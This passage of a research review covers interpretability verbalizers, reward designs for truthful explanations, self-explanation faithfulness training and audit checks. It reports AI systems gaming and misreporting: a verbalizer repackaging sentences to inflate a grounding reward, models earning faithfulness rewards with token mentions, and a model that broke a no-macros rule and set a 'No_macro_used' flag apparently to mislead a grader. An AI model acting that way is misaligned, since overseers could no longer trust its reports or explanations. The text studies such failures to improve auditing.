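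That weakens the idea that the NLA found causes nobody would have thought of. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, and a list of guesses doesn't show which one is right. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.5's first guess was the fault in the training data in only 3 of 10 attempts. The NLA's repeated mentions of Russian gave the researchers a reason to check that guess before the others.

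## Rewarding true claims, or training the target model instead

A reconstruction reward doesn't measure whether claims are true. Flow-NLA, the modified reward that Lek and colleagues tried, still left most claims unsupported. Other researchers have rewarded grounded or true claims directly, given the verbalizer more activations to read, or trained the target model to keep certain facts readable. Training usually improves whatever metric it optimises, so a fix is more convincing if it also improves something the reward didn't measure.

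### A reward for grounding

Dingeto tried to make the released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer write more claims that the reconstruction depends on. He trained it with a reward that scored grounding clause by clause, using either GRPO or rejection sampling, in which the verbalizer writes several explanations and learns from the best-scoring ones. Both methods raised the reward, but when he repeated the audit that flips one claim at a time, the share of grounded claims had hardly changed.

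| Training | Drop above 0.02 | Drop above 0.05 | Drop above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original verbalizer | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Rejection sampling on grounding | 4.6% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| GRPO on grounding | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

These differences are within the audit's margin of error. The audit misses some grounded claims, so it could have overlooked a small improvement. But Dingeto's statistics on the text suggest that the reward rose because the verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences.

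Suppose, for example, that the reward is the share of an explanation's clauses that lower the reconstruction score when altered. An explanation makes four claims about a passage, each in its own short sentence: it is about a royal court, it names King Sejong, it is set in 1519, and it quotes the annals. Only the mention of the court affects the reconstruction, so the explanation scores 25%. If the verbalizer puts all four claims into one clause, altering that clause removes the mention of the court along with the other claims, and the score rises to 100%. An audit that flips each claim separately would still show that only one of the four is grounded.

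This is the clearest small example of gaming an explanation metric, because the reward was meant to measure faithfulness and the trick is visible in the text. The trick worked because the verbalizer controlled where each scored unit began and ended. The audit picked out individual claims, so dividing the text differently did not affect its results.

Even a real increase in grounding would not have made the explanations true. In Dingeto's story about Mia in the forest, the reconstruction depended on the false word "market", so rewarding grounding would have reinforced that word.

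Denamganaï suggests adding a term that does depend on truth. The reconstructor would score a true account of an activation and several rivals, each with something false in it. A typical loss for this kind of comparison is

max(0, γ − s_true + s_rival)

where s_true is the score of the true account, s_rival is the highest score among the rivals, and γ is the margin by which the true account should win. Once it leads by that margin, the loss is zero.

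He has not trained a pair this way, and the main obstacle is finding accounts known to be true. His own experiment treated the verbalizer's explanations as true, but training on them would teach the pair to prefer the verbalizer's errors to other errors. The rival accounts also need checking, since a judge found that only 48% of his one-claim edits changed the meaning. Some only replaced a word with a near-synonym, such as "benefits" with "advantages".

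### Checking names against the source

An informal experiment from July 2026 used a much simpler test of truth on Qwen3.6-27B. A program finds the names and numbers in an explanation and searches the source text for each one. If the explanation mentions Jake and 17, and only Jake occurs in the text, the fact-checking score is 0.5. Training adds this score to the reconstruction reward.

Ordinary training had already raised FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but about 90% of the specific details in the explanations had no support in the source. The new reward more than tripled the fact-checking score without reducing FVE.

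| Steps with the new reward | Fact-checking score | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.413 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

This is roughly what we would expect from the relabelling argument. If true and false names can work equally well for reconstruction, an additional reward can favour the true ones without lowering the reconstruction score.

The fact-checking score was part of the reward, so its rise alone is weak evidence of better explanations. A separate comparison is more informative: ten language-model judges preferred the explanations from the new training 83.6% of the time (interval 75.6% to 89.4%). In an earlier comparison, the judges preferred explanations produced after ordinary reinforcement learning to those produced before it only 54.5% of the time, which is compatible with chance.

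The result is preliminary because it comes from one model and was scored by exact string match. The program would reject "seventeen" if the text has "17", and it would accept an explanation that attributes Mike's action to Jake. The verbalizer could also raise its score by leaving out names it can't read, which would make the explanations more honest but wouldn't mean it had learned to recover more names. Counting the correct names per explanation would distinguish the two cases.

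In the same experiment, reconstruction also depended heavily on details. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. This result may be consistent with Dingeto's audit, in which individual details rarely mattered, because changing every detail at once also removes the clues they give to the subject. In one sample, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment", which changed the subject from maps to payments.

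*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards separately, so its results show more directly what each reward improves. Its method, AVPO (which is not an NLA), reconstructs the source text from one activation, and a separate model then answers questions using only that reconstruction. After supervised training, the researchers sample eight reconstructions of each text and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two outputs more probable relative to the worse.

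One reward measures whether the reconstruction supports a correct answer about the gist of the source, and another does the same for a detail. The third compares names and numbers using F1, which falls for both wrong names and missing ones, so omitting every doubtful name works less well than under the exact-match reward on Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after one round of DPO.

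| Reward | Gist | Detail | F1 for names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| Gist | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| Detail | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 |
| Names and numbers | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| All three | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |

Rewarding gist improved answers about details more than rewarding details did, but it made names and numbers less accurate. Rewarding names and numbers barely improved anything. Qwen3-32B answered the questions, graded the answers and supplied the rewards, so the gain on details could partly reflect that model's biases.

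Zhao and colleagues also tested AVPO on unfamiliar texts with a different judge, GPT-4.1-mini. After four rounds of DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, recovery of the intent behind harmful requests rose from 0.64 to 0.77, and recovery of patients' main complaints from clinical summaries from 0.38 to 0.51. This is good evidence that the improvement in gist is real.

The same training made outputs less accurate on some details. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the answering model's score when given no text. Accuracy on age, within two years, fell from 49% to 27%. Outputs also became more repetitive. The share in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28%.

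AVPO invented patients' names 10% of the time, compared with 87–99% for three earlier verbalizers. The rewards didn't cause this improvement, because the rate was already 6% before DPO. AVPO recovered the right name at most 3% of the time, so it usually omitted the name.

### Rewarding a judge's verdict

Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to check whole claims instead of just names. For each activation, Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, four possible continuations sampled from the target model, and a group of competing explanations. It scored each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9. If s is this score, the reward became

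reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4

with β = 0.0213. A perfect score therefore adds 0.0213 and the worst subtracts the same amount. The researchers chose β so that the judge contributed about half of the variation in reward.

The first method tried was to penalize false claims throughout training. The explanations then contained fewer false claims, but mainly because they became vague and hedged. For example, one passage announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and then at Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the penalty described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university.

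The vaguer explanation is better for a reader who would otherwise believe the event took place in Berkeley. It may be the right answer if the activation doesn't contain the university's name. But a verbalizer can also be vague about information it could have read from the activation. The rate of false claims falls in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

Bazzani and Mossing therefore added the judge only for the last 50 iterations, after 500 of ordinary training. The judge's rubric also gives almost no credit to true but uninformative statements. This training raised claim accuracy substantially, while Opus's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

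Opus also graded the accuracy of the claims, so the gain in accuracy is close to what the reward measured. The test was somewhat independent, because Opus split each explanation into claims and checked them separately, and about a third of the texts were chatbot conversations, which the NLAs had not trained on. On the other evaluations, the researchers saw no meaningful decline except in detecting concepts they had injected into the target model. Using the judge evidently reduced false claims without making the explanations much less useful, but there is little evidence that it made them more useful for an audit.

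### Giving the verbalizer more to read

Rewarding true claims can't help a verbalizer report information that its input doesn't contain. Bazzani and Mossing therefore also changed the verbalizer's input, and tested the changes on audit-like tasks with known answers.

These include the questions mentioned earlier about blog authors, books and essay writers, with 849 to 996 texts for each. They also include the hint task, which has 876 cases and tests whether a misleading mark caused a wrong answer.

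Another task tests whether explanations reveal fabrication. The researchers wrote 62 clerical tasks that Qwen3-8B can't complete because a tool is broken, and kept the cases where it reliably made up a result without admitting it. A judge looked for explanations that described the result as invented, such as by mentioning "mock license records". On transcripts without fabrication, the judge gave a false positive about 1% of the time. However, the broken tool is visible in the transcript, so the verbalizer might have inferred the fabrication from the context. Results also varied too much between training runs for the researchers to use this task to compare recipes.

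Other tests included guessing the secret words of specially trained models and detecting injected concepts. The researchers trained three NLAs with each main recipe.

The ordinary NLA reads one activation from layer 24. The multilayer version reads 28 activations at the same position, one from each of layers 8 to 35, but still reconstructs only layer 24. It was better at recovering secret words that the ordinary NLA could read more reliably from an early layer. It also detected injected concepts better, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had injected them at layer 12, which the multilayer version reads directly. On the remaining tasks, it did about as well as the ordinary NLA or better.

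Next, the researchers added a weighted average of the layer-24 activations from all earlier positions and trained the verbalizer's input system to choose the weights. This improved performance on historical period but made little difference elsewhere.

They combined the multilayer input, the weighted average and the brief training with a judge into one improved NLA, which beat the ordinary one on most evaluations. Only claim accuracy closely resembled anything in the reward, so the gains on the other evaluations are good evidence that the extra input helped. But no change to the recipe clearly improved performance on the hint task or on authors' ages.

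Extra input can also encourage the verbalizer to copy. Another version read the activations of twelve consecutive positions and quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens of the source, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64. The twelve-position NLA reached about 0.8, so much of its score could have come from quotation. Bazzani and Mossing saw no serious harm from this on their evaluations, but those evaluations might not reveal the harm if the quotations contain useful clues.

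They also tried averaging activations over a window of text to make long transcripts less work to audit. Wider windows made secret words harder to recover, because these words appeared in the verbalizer's output mainly when it read activations from the start of the model's reply. Wider windows also made fabrication easier to detect, until they extended beyond the invented text. Training on a mixture of single activations and averages over 4 to 256 positions improved the recovery of secret words and injected concepts from wide windows.

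### Training the target model

All these repairs leave the target model unchanged. If its activations don't retain a fact, no reward can train the verbalizer to recover it. Dingeto therefore tried training the target model itself.

The simplest way to do this is to pull each activation towards its own reconstruction, but in his sandbox this destroyed information at every strength he tried. A reconstruction contains only what the verbalizer conveyed, so moving the activation closer to it erases the rest. The target model still predicted text as well as before, but even new probes could no longer read facts that had been readable. An activation and its reconstruction can therefore agree more closely because the activation has lost information, even if the description hasn't improved.

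RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors, uses outside facts as targets instead. A developer chooses the content that should stay readable, and small linear classifiers, called heads, learn to predict it from the target model's activations. The heads and the target model train together on

L = L_LM(θ) + w · L_heads(φ, h(θ))

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, θ and φ are the parameters of the model and the heads, h is the activation, and w sets how much the heads matter. The heads' error changes the model as well as the heads, so the model learns to store the chosen content where a linear classifier can find it.

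In the sandbox, this raised the prediction loss by only 0.001 nats per token. New probes could then read the chosen facts perfectly in all five runs. New verbalizers stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The verbalizers had no reward for truth, so this gain went beyond what RECAP had optimised. They still guessed facts that the story had not yet mentioned, mostly wrongly, but the reconstruction no longer depended on those guesses.

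Dingeto also used RECAP while continuing to train Pythia-160M on real text. The heads had to identify which of 64 chosen words had occurred in the preceding 64 tokens. The language-modeling loss was 0.010 nats per token higher with RECAP, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1%. Across three runs, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.015 to +0.034, so the true difference could be zero.

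| Measure | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Words stated by the verbalizer that had occurred in the passage | 6% | 44% |
| Chosen words in the passage that the verbalizer stated | 7% | 29% |
| Stated words that were grounded, at a threshold of 0.02 | 48% | 78% |
| AUROC of a new probe at separating true claims from false ones | 0.823 | 0.965 |

The share of true claims was 44–46% across three RECAP models, compared with at most about 6% for ordinary models. This is a large improvement, but more than half the claims were still false. At least a third were grounded despite being false, so RECAP did not remove whatever the reconstructor was getting from false words, although it had done so in the sandbox.

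The verbalizer was now the main obstacle. A probe reading the same activations could find as many of the chosen words as the verbalizer did, and about 80% of the words it named were correct. In a redesigned verbalizer, the chosen words were readable from its internal state just before it started writing, but only 56–63% of the words it wrote were correct. A larger model and a direct reward for truth didn't close the gap.

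### Letting a probe check the text

Since the probe was more reliable than the verbalizer, Dingeto suggests using it to check the verbalizer's claims. On the RECAP version of Pythia, the probe flagged 93% of the false claims, and 87% of its flags were correct.

A stress test replaced true words in explanations with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. The probe still separated true words from false ones on the RECAP model, with an AUROC of 0.952, but on the ordinary model its AUROC fell to 0.508, about chance.

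The probe reads the activation, so editing the text cannot change its output. But the result on the ordinary model shows that this independence isn't enough, because the activation must also hold the relevant fact in a form the probe can use.

The heads can fail much as the grounding reward does. When Dingeto increased the number of chosen words to 512, the heads in his first version reduced their loss by always predicting that a word was absent. This was usually correct because most of the words were rare, but new probes could not read the words from the activation. Giving more weight to the rare positive cases fixed the problem, but training then raised the model's next-token loss by more than before, 0.14–0.20 nats per token, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 13–18%.

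The benefit also fades if later training leaves out the heads. Most of it disappeared within 250 steps, and new probes couldn't recover it. Using the heads on every tenth step preserved most of the benefit. A developer would therefore have to keep using RECAP in every later stage of training. Developers also can't add it to a model whose parameters are fixed.

Even if a decoder reads a fact correctly, the model may not use that fact. When Dingeto altered the activation that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed.

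RECAP's most serious limit is that it helps only with the content designated for training. On words the heads had never learned, the probe's AUROC for random false words was 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without it. Words from the passage are easy to train on because a program can check which ones occurred, but an auditor can check that too. To use RECAP for an unspoken suspicion or plan, a developer would first need training examples with known answers.

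## Language models rewarded for faithful accounts of their own decisions

Language models can also explain their own answers, but those explanations may omit what caused the answer. Because a transcript doesn't record this cause, researchers can create a known one by adding a factor to the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B for mentioning an added factor exactly when it had changed their answer. Scores rose sharply on questions like those in training. But a model can earn this reward by mentioning the factor without identifying it as an influence on the answer.

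### Rewarding a mention

The researchers give the example of asking a model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but when the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, it answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. The added word changed the model's decision, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

In some runs the added factor was a random word that fitted the grammar of the sentence. In others it was a sentence suggesting a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Training worked as follows:

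1. The model answers the original question and, in a separate conversation, the changed one. The factor counts as influential if the two answers differ.
2. The model receives the changed question with its answer to it, and writes 16 explanations.
3. A program searches each explanation for the added word or for the source of the suggestion, such as "teacher".
4. An explanation earns 1 if it mentions an influential factor or omits one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise.
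5. GRPO updates the model using these rewards.

Unlike a reconstruction reward, this one depends on a fact about how the model behaves, so consistently mentioning the wrong factors would lose reward.

### The correlation score

Cheah and colleagues measure the result with the phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test (Phi-CCT), from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025). Phi-CCT is the correlation, across cases, between whether a factor changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it.

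| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the decision | a = 40 | b = 10 |
| Did not change it | c = 10 | d = 40 |

The score is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

which here is (1,600 − 100) / 2,500, or 0.6. The average reward is 0.8, since 80 of the 100 explanations get it right.

A model that always mentions the factor has a = c = 50 and b = d = 0, so ad − bc is zero. A model that never mentions it has a = c = 0, so ad − bc is again zero. Strictly, the correlation is undefined in both cases, because the mentions don't vary and the denominator is also zero, but the researchers count it as a score of zero. Mentioning the factor at random 30% of the time doesn't help either, because the expected counts are a = c = 15 and b = d = 35, which make ad and bc equal. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* proves that no strategy has an expected score above zero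 without some information about which words matter.

The reward itself lacks this protection. If only 10 of the 100 factors were influential, a model that never mentioned any would earn an average reward of 0.9. Cheah and colleagues therefore balanced their data so that half the factors were influential, and a model that always mentioned every factor, or never mentioned any, would average 0.5.

### Better on familiar questions than on new ones

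The researchers trained the models on two datasets, one about whether a sentence follows from another and one about social situations. They then tested the models on held-out questions from these datasets and on questions from two other datasets. The table gives scores for models trained and tested on the same kind of factor.

| Model | Added factor | Familiar datasets, before | Familiar datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
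|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Suggested answer | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B | Suggested answer | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

Training worked well on familiar datasets. On new ones, scores for suggested answers rose substantially for Qwen and moderately for Llama, but scores for random words stayed near zero. Cheah and colleagues describe generalization across datasets as consistent, but this is true only for suggested answers.

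Much of this difference could come from a simple rule, which is to mention the teacher whenever the model's answer matches the teacher's suggestion. The model could follow this rule without any information about how it reached its decision, because the suggestion and its answer are both in its context when it writes the explanation. When the two match, the suggestion probably changed the decision, since the suggested answers are always wrong and the model would often have answered correctly without them. The rule would work on any dataset, whereas a random word offers no such clue. Cases where the model would have chosen the suggested answer anyway could show whether it relies on the rule, because a faithful explanation should then leave the teacher out.

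The researchers also tested whether training on one kind of factor helps with the other. In their results table, Llama scored 0.178 on random words after training on suggested answers, but only 0.057 on suggested answers after training on random words, up from 0.038 before training. In the text, they instead give 0.178 as the score on suggested answers after training on random words, and take this as a hint that Llama had learned an abstract rule about disclosure. Qwen showed no clear transfer on the familiar datasets in either direction.

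The labels are another source of uncertainty, because Cheah and colleagues recorded which factors were influential only once, before training. A word that used to change the model's answer may no longer do so after training. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final test uses the old decisions or the new ones. If it uses the old ones, the model's score is based on explanations of decisions it might no longer make. If it uses the new ones, part of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels, as the researchers warn.

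*Introspective Coupling* (2026) studies this problem directly. It trains a model on explanations of the model's original behaviour, then checks whether the new explanations better fit the original model or the changed one. The paper reports that explanations can follow the change in behaviour even though the training labels stay fixed. That makes old labels less worrying, but Cheah and colleagues did not measure how far their own models had drifted.

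### Length and overlap

Cheah and colleagues monitored two signs of gaming. One was explanation length, because a model that writes less has fewer chances to mention an irrelevant factor by accident. They decided that a systematic difference in length between explanations that mention such a factor and those that don't would suggest a shortcut.

Training did shorten the explanations, especially those without a mention. The researchers call this a "risk-averse" strategy and acknowledge that shorter explanations may leave out context a human overseer needs. They also present their analysis as ruling out reward gaming, but by their own criterion this monitor found a possible case of it. The shortening could be innocent, since there is less to explain when the model has no influence to disclose. Longer explanations are also more likely to contain any given word, so those with a mention would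 tend to be longer even without gaming.

The other monitor was overlap, the number of distinct words an explanation shares with the prompt, divided by the explanation's length. A model that copies the prompt will always include the added factor. Overlap did not rise significantly in the explanations that correctly mentioned an influential factor, so wholesale copying is unlikely to explain the scores.

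But a model doesn't need to copy the prompt to mention a colleague. In one example, Qwen had to say whether a cyclist riding down the road was fixing his bike. It answered "no" by itself, and "maybe" when told that a colleague had chosen that option. The trained model's explanation gives 51 words of reasons why the sentence doesn't settle the matter, then adds "The colleague's answer of C is correct". Those seven words earned the full reward, although they don't give the colleague's choice as the reason for the model's answer. Neither monitor would detect this, because one short sentence barely changes length or overlap.

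The program that searches for mentions can also reward or penalize a model for restating the question. One question, to which the word "early" had been added, asked whether the poet Rumi's "early" work appeared as a serial in a magazine. Both untrained models repeated "early work" in their explanations. Qwen scored 1 because the added word had changed its answer, and Llama scored 0 because its answer hadn't changed.

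The scores therefore show that the trained models can, to some extent, select when to mention a factor, but not that they disclose its influence. A stricter test would give a reader only the explanation and ask them to predict what the model would have answered without the factor. A reader given the cyclist explanation would probably predict "maybe" again, which is wrong.

### Explaining a reward model's preferences

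*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to explain reward models, which score other models' answers. The explainer reads a question and two responses, is told which one the reward model scored higher, and lists behaviours that may have earned the higher score, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity".

The explainer first learns from lists written by GPT-4o. It then proposes new behaviours for 4,000 pairs of responses, and another language model tests each behaviour by editing the responses. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scored response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scored response should lower that one's score. DPO then uses the behaviours that pass both tests as preferred outputs and an equal number of the rest as rejected outputs.

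The main test of the finished explainer repeats this procedure on 300 new pairs. The table shows the results for one reward model, FsfairX, with an explainer based on Qwen3-4B.

| Test | Before DPO | After DPO | Relation to the training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both edits move the score as expected | 32.3% | 48.4% | Same criterion and reward model, but new pairs and a different editing model |
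| A judge given one behaviour identifies the higher-scored response | 73.6% | 91.6% | No editing, but the behaviour must point towards the same response as in training |
| A judge rates the list from 0 to 2 | 1.33 | 1.65 | No editing, but also rewards behaviours clearer in the higher-scored response |

The main test is therefore independent of the training examples but not of the training criterion. It shows that what the explainer learned works on new pairs and doesn't depend on one editing model. It can't reveal weaknesses in the criterion. Dingeto's separate audit did reveal such a weakness, showing that his verbalizer had raised its grounding reward by repackaging sentences.

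The criterion is lenient because it counts any change in the expected direction, however small. In a question about classifying animals, the two responses were 3.68 points apart. Adding "clarifies ambiguous categories with explanations" to the worse one raised its score by only 0.30, but the behaviour still passed. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of behaviours would pass both tests.

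An edit can also change more than the behaviour it is meant to test. When someone asked why cattle can fly, the lower-scored response muddled the facts about whether cattle have wings. To make it answer "directly", the editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly", and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The rise may be due to the clear correct answer that the edit also supplied. The opposite edit was a cleaner test because it kept the facts of the higher-scored response and moved the answer to the end. The score fell from 7.06 to 5.75.

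He et al. provide more independent evidence by using the explanations to repair reward models. They picked out behaviours that seemed to raise scores without improving a response, such as padding and confident wording, then trained each reward model to prefer better responses without them. On RewardHackBench, a benchmark of such flaws, FsfairX improved from 70.2% to 77.8%, compared with 74.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. Two other reward models also did better with targeted data than with ordinary data, by 2.5 and 0.4 percentage points.

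This is good evidence that the explanations can be useful. He and colleagues did not repeat the repair with explanations from the explainer as it was before DPO, so the result isn't evidence that DPO made them useful.

### Training on the results of experiments

If an experiment gives the right answer, a model can learn that answer directly instead of earning a reward for related text. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a fixed target model, then trained a copy of it to state the results. In one task, the target answers a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. The copy must say whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and what the answer would be.

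Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time after this training, up from 8.9% before it. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same results about Qwen, got both right 58.1% of the time. Llama also predicted its own results better than Qwen predicted them (63.8% against 56.7%), so Qwen's advantage isn't just greater skill at the task. A copy of the target model may succeed by working out what it would answer without the hint, which is a legitimate way to predict the target's behaviour.

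In another task, the researchers replaced part of the target's internal state with the state from a different sentence, and the copy had to predict the effect. Qwen was right 64.0% of the time. A version trained without the inserted activation still reached 59.9%, so most of this accuracy came from the prompt rather than the activation.

This kind of training avoids several of the earlier problems. The explainer and scorer can't develop a private code, because no scorer adapts to the explainer's wording. The model also can't raise its score just by adding a sentence that mentions the hint, because the target output states whether the answer would change.

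This training requires someone to run an experiment for each example, and it can only cover questions that an experiment can answer. The explainer may also learn the experiment's mistakes. In a third task, Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe internal features, using labels that an automated procedure had written. When they examined 100 descriptions that a judge had scored zero, they attributed about 27% to clear errors by the explainer and 43.5% to poor labels. For instance, a feature that responds to "rather than" and "not" was labeled as detecting technical terms about computing. The trained explainer correctly described it as detecting comparisons and contrasts.

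A model that can answer a direct question about an influence also won't necessarily mention it unprompted. Cheah and colleagues trained other versions of their models to answer yes or no when asked whether an added factor had changed their decision. When that factor was a random word, Qwen's answers correlated with the truth at 0.552 on familiar datasets and 0.115 on new ones. But when these models explained their decisions, they often failed to mention influences they had learned to detect, or said that the word had made no difference.

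## Which checks detect which failure

A verbalizer can earn a high reconstruction score in several ways, and no single check tells them all apart. For example, paraphrasing an explanation can expose information hidden in the wording, but it doesn't expose a false name, because the paraphrase keeps the name. To choose a check, an auditor needs some idea of how the verbalizer might have earned the score, because a check is useful only if its result would be different in that case.

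### Six ways to earn a high score

| How the verbalizer earned the score | What the reconstruction relies on | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Theme alone | True words about the subject | The names and numbers are right too |
| Last-token quotation | The passage's closing words | The rest of the text describes the activation |
| Private code | False words that the reconstructor has learned to decode | A word is true because the score depends on it |
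| Identification | Anything that separates this activation from others | A text that picks out the activation also describes it |
| Restating the prompt | Accurate text that the auditor already has | The explanation reveals something about the model |
| Gaming an added reward | Often the same words as before | A higher value of the added measure means truer text |

When the score comes from the theme alone, it is accurate, and the only mistake is to trust the details. A private code is more dangerous because the score depends on the false words.

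The categories overlap. A theme, a closing word or a private code can each be enough to identify an activation, so identification is more a result of the other strategies than a strategy of its own. Quoting the end of a passage also restates part of the prompt. An added reward can strengthen any of these strategies.

One explanation can therefore fail in several ways at once. It might state the theme of a court chronicle correctly, quote its last word, and replace the king's name with another that the reconstructor can decode. The theme and the last word would be accurate, but both would already be in the transcript.

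### What each check catches and misses

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the explanation | Codes in word choice, order or spelling | Private codes that use meaning, such as a swapped name | One model call and one reconstructor pass per rewrite |
| Independent reconstructor | Private codes of both kinds | Associations that both reconstructors inherited; false details that neither uses | Training a second reconstructor on reliable descriptions |
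| Claim flips crossed with truth | Scores earned by theme alone; false words that matter to the score | Details that the text repeats or the activation encodes weakly; it can't tell a near miss from a code | One checked edit per claim, plus a way to establish the truth |
| Slots the activation cannot contain | Private codes in words that have nothing true to report | Codes in all other words | Special texts with random values, but no judge |
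| Planted sentences | Training too weak to remove useless text | False words that take up no extra space | A separate warm start and training run |
| Hard negatives | Scores earned by theme alone | False claims about anything except the tested difference | Matched pairs of passages, each with a question |
| State swaps | Readouts that ignore the activation; restating the prompt, if the text stays the same | Restating the prompt, if the text changes too | Low with two prompts, high with fine-tuned models |
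| Prompt-only baseline | Restating the prompt | Private codes and false details | One model call per question |
| Probes | False claims about a property that the probe can read | Anything without labelled examples; whether the model uses the property | Labelled data, and refitting when the target model changes |
| Length and overlap monitors | Gaming by copying, padding or leaving things out | A short sentence that earns the whole reward | Almost nothing |

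An activation that can't contain a random value can still contain the target model's guess at it. Suppose a program draws a lottery number after the point where the researcher reads the activation. If the model tends to guess 7 in some contexts and 12 in others, an explanation that gives the guess may be grounded without any private code. A slot for such a value works best if the model's guess hardly varies between passages.

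Because flips can't tell a near miss from a private code, they work best together with an independent reconstructor.

Probes rarely raise false alarms if only their high-confidence predictions count, but they can then miss many false claims. In his sandbox of invented stories, Dingeto flagged a claim whenever a probe was more than 90% confident of a different answer. On an ordinary target model, all 27 flags were correct, but the verbalizer had made 733 false claims about things the activation could have contained. The probes' confidence on most slots was too low to trigger a flag.

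Probes also go out of date. Dingeto found that probes fitted to a model partway through training performed at nearly chance level within 1,500 further steps. The information was still in the activations, and a linear map (with an offset) from the new activations to the old ones restored the probes without new labels. An auditor who reuses an old probe on an updated model could mistake this drift for a loss of information.

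An example from Anthropic's audit of another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, shows why the prompt-only baseline matters. The model was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and it added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true, to its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader. But anyone who read the instructions and the script would probably suspect the same thing, so the verbalizer could have inferred it from the text. Explanations that mentioned a grader before the model wrote the variable would be stronger evidence, if nothing earlier in the transcript suggested one.

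A stricter baseline is to ask the target model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss asking it afterwards whether a transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer the NLA because the model might lie, and because a follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole context. Those are good reasons not to treat the answer as a record of what the model believed at the time, but the extra inference makes the answer a better baseline because it is harder for the NLA to beat.

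Compute limits all of these checks. An NLA for a Claude model writes about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical to explain in full. Checks that need several explanations of the same activation, or several edits of each explanation, are therefore realistic only on a sample. The auditor should choose that sample before reading the explanations, because otherwise the most striking explanations will get most of the attention.

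### Null controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analyses made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends running the same analysis on such networks and comparing the scores. For B random networks, the p-value is

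p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this check to linear probes. In BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. The significance threshold was an uncorrected 5%, so at least five of the random copies must have matched the trained model at each layer. For parts of speech, probes on the trained model did significantly better only at the middle layers.

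Another experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations for their names. Probes on the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. When all the layers above the embeddings were replaced with random ones, probes at the last layer still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than this, so the model had added geographical structure, but much of what the probes found was already in the word embeddings.

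The random networks do well because a random layer scrambles a word's embedding without erasing it. Similarly, if a probe used to check an explanation can read a property from an activation, the property is present there, but the model may not have computed it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't test verbalizers, but its idea is easy to extend to them. The simplest version is to give the verbalizer a random vector of the usual length. It will probably still write several confident snippets, because its warm start trained it to do so for every input. That result would show that a confident tone is no evidence that an explanation is based on the input vector. It wouldn't show that the verbalizer's explanations of real activations are empty, since it never saw random vectors in training.

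Checking each explanation against a passage from a different document is more informative, because some claims, such as "formal English prose", are true of much of any corpus. If a judge finds that 30% of claims fit their own passage and 25% fit a passage from another document, most of the apparent accuracy comes from claims that would fit many passages.

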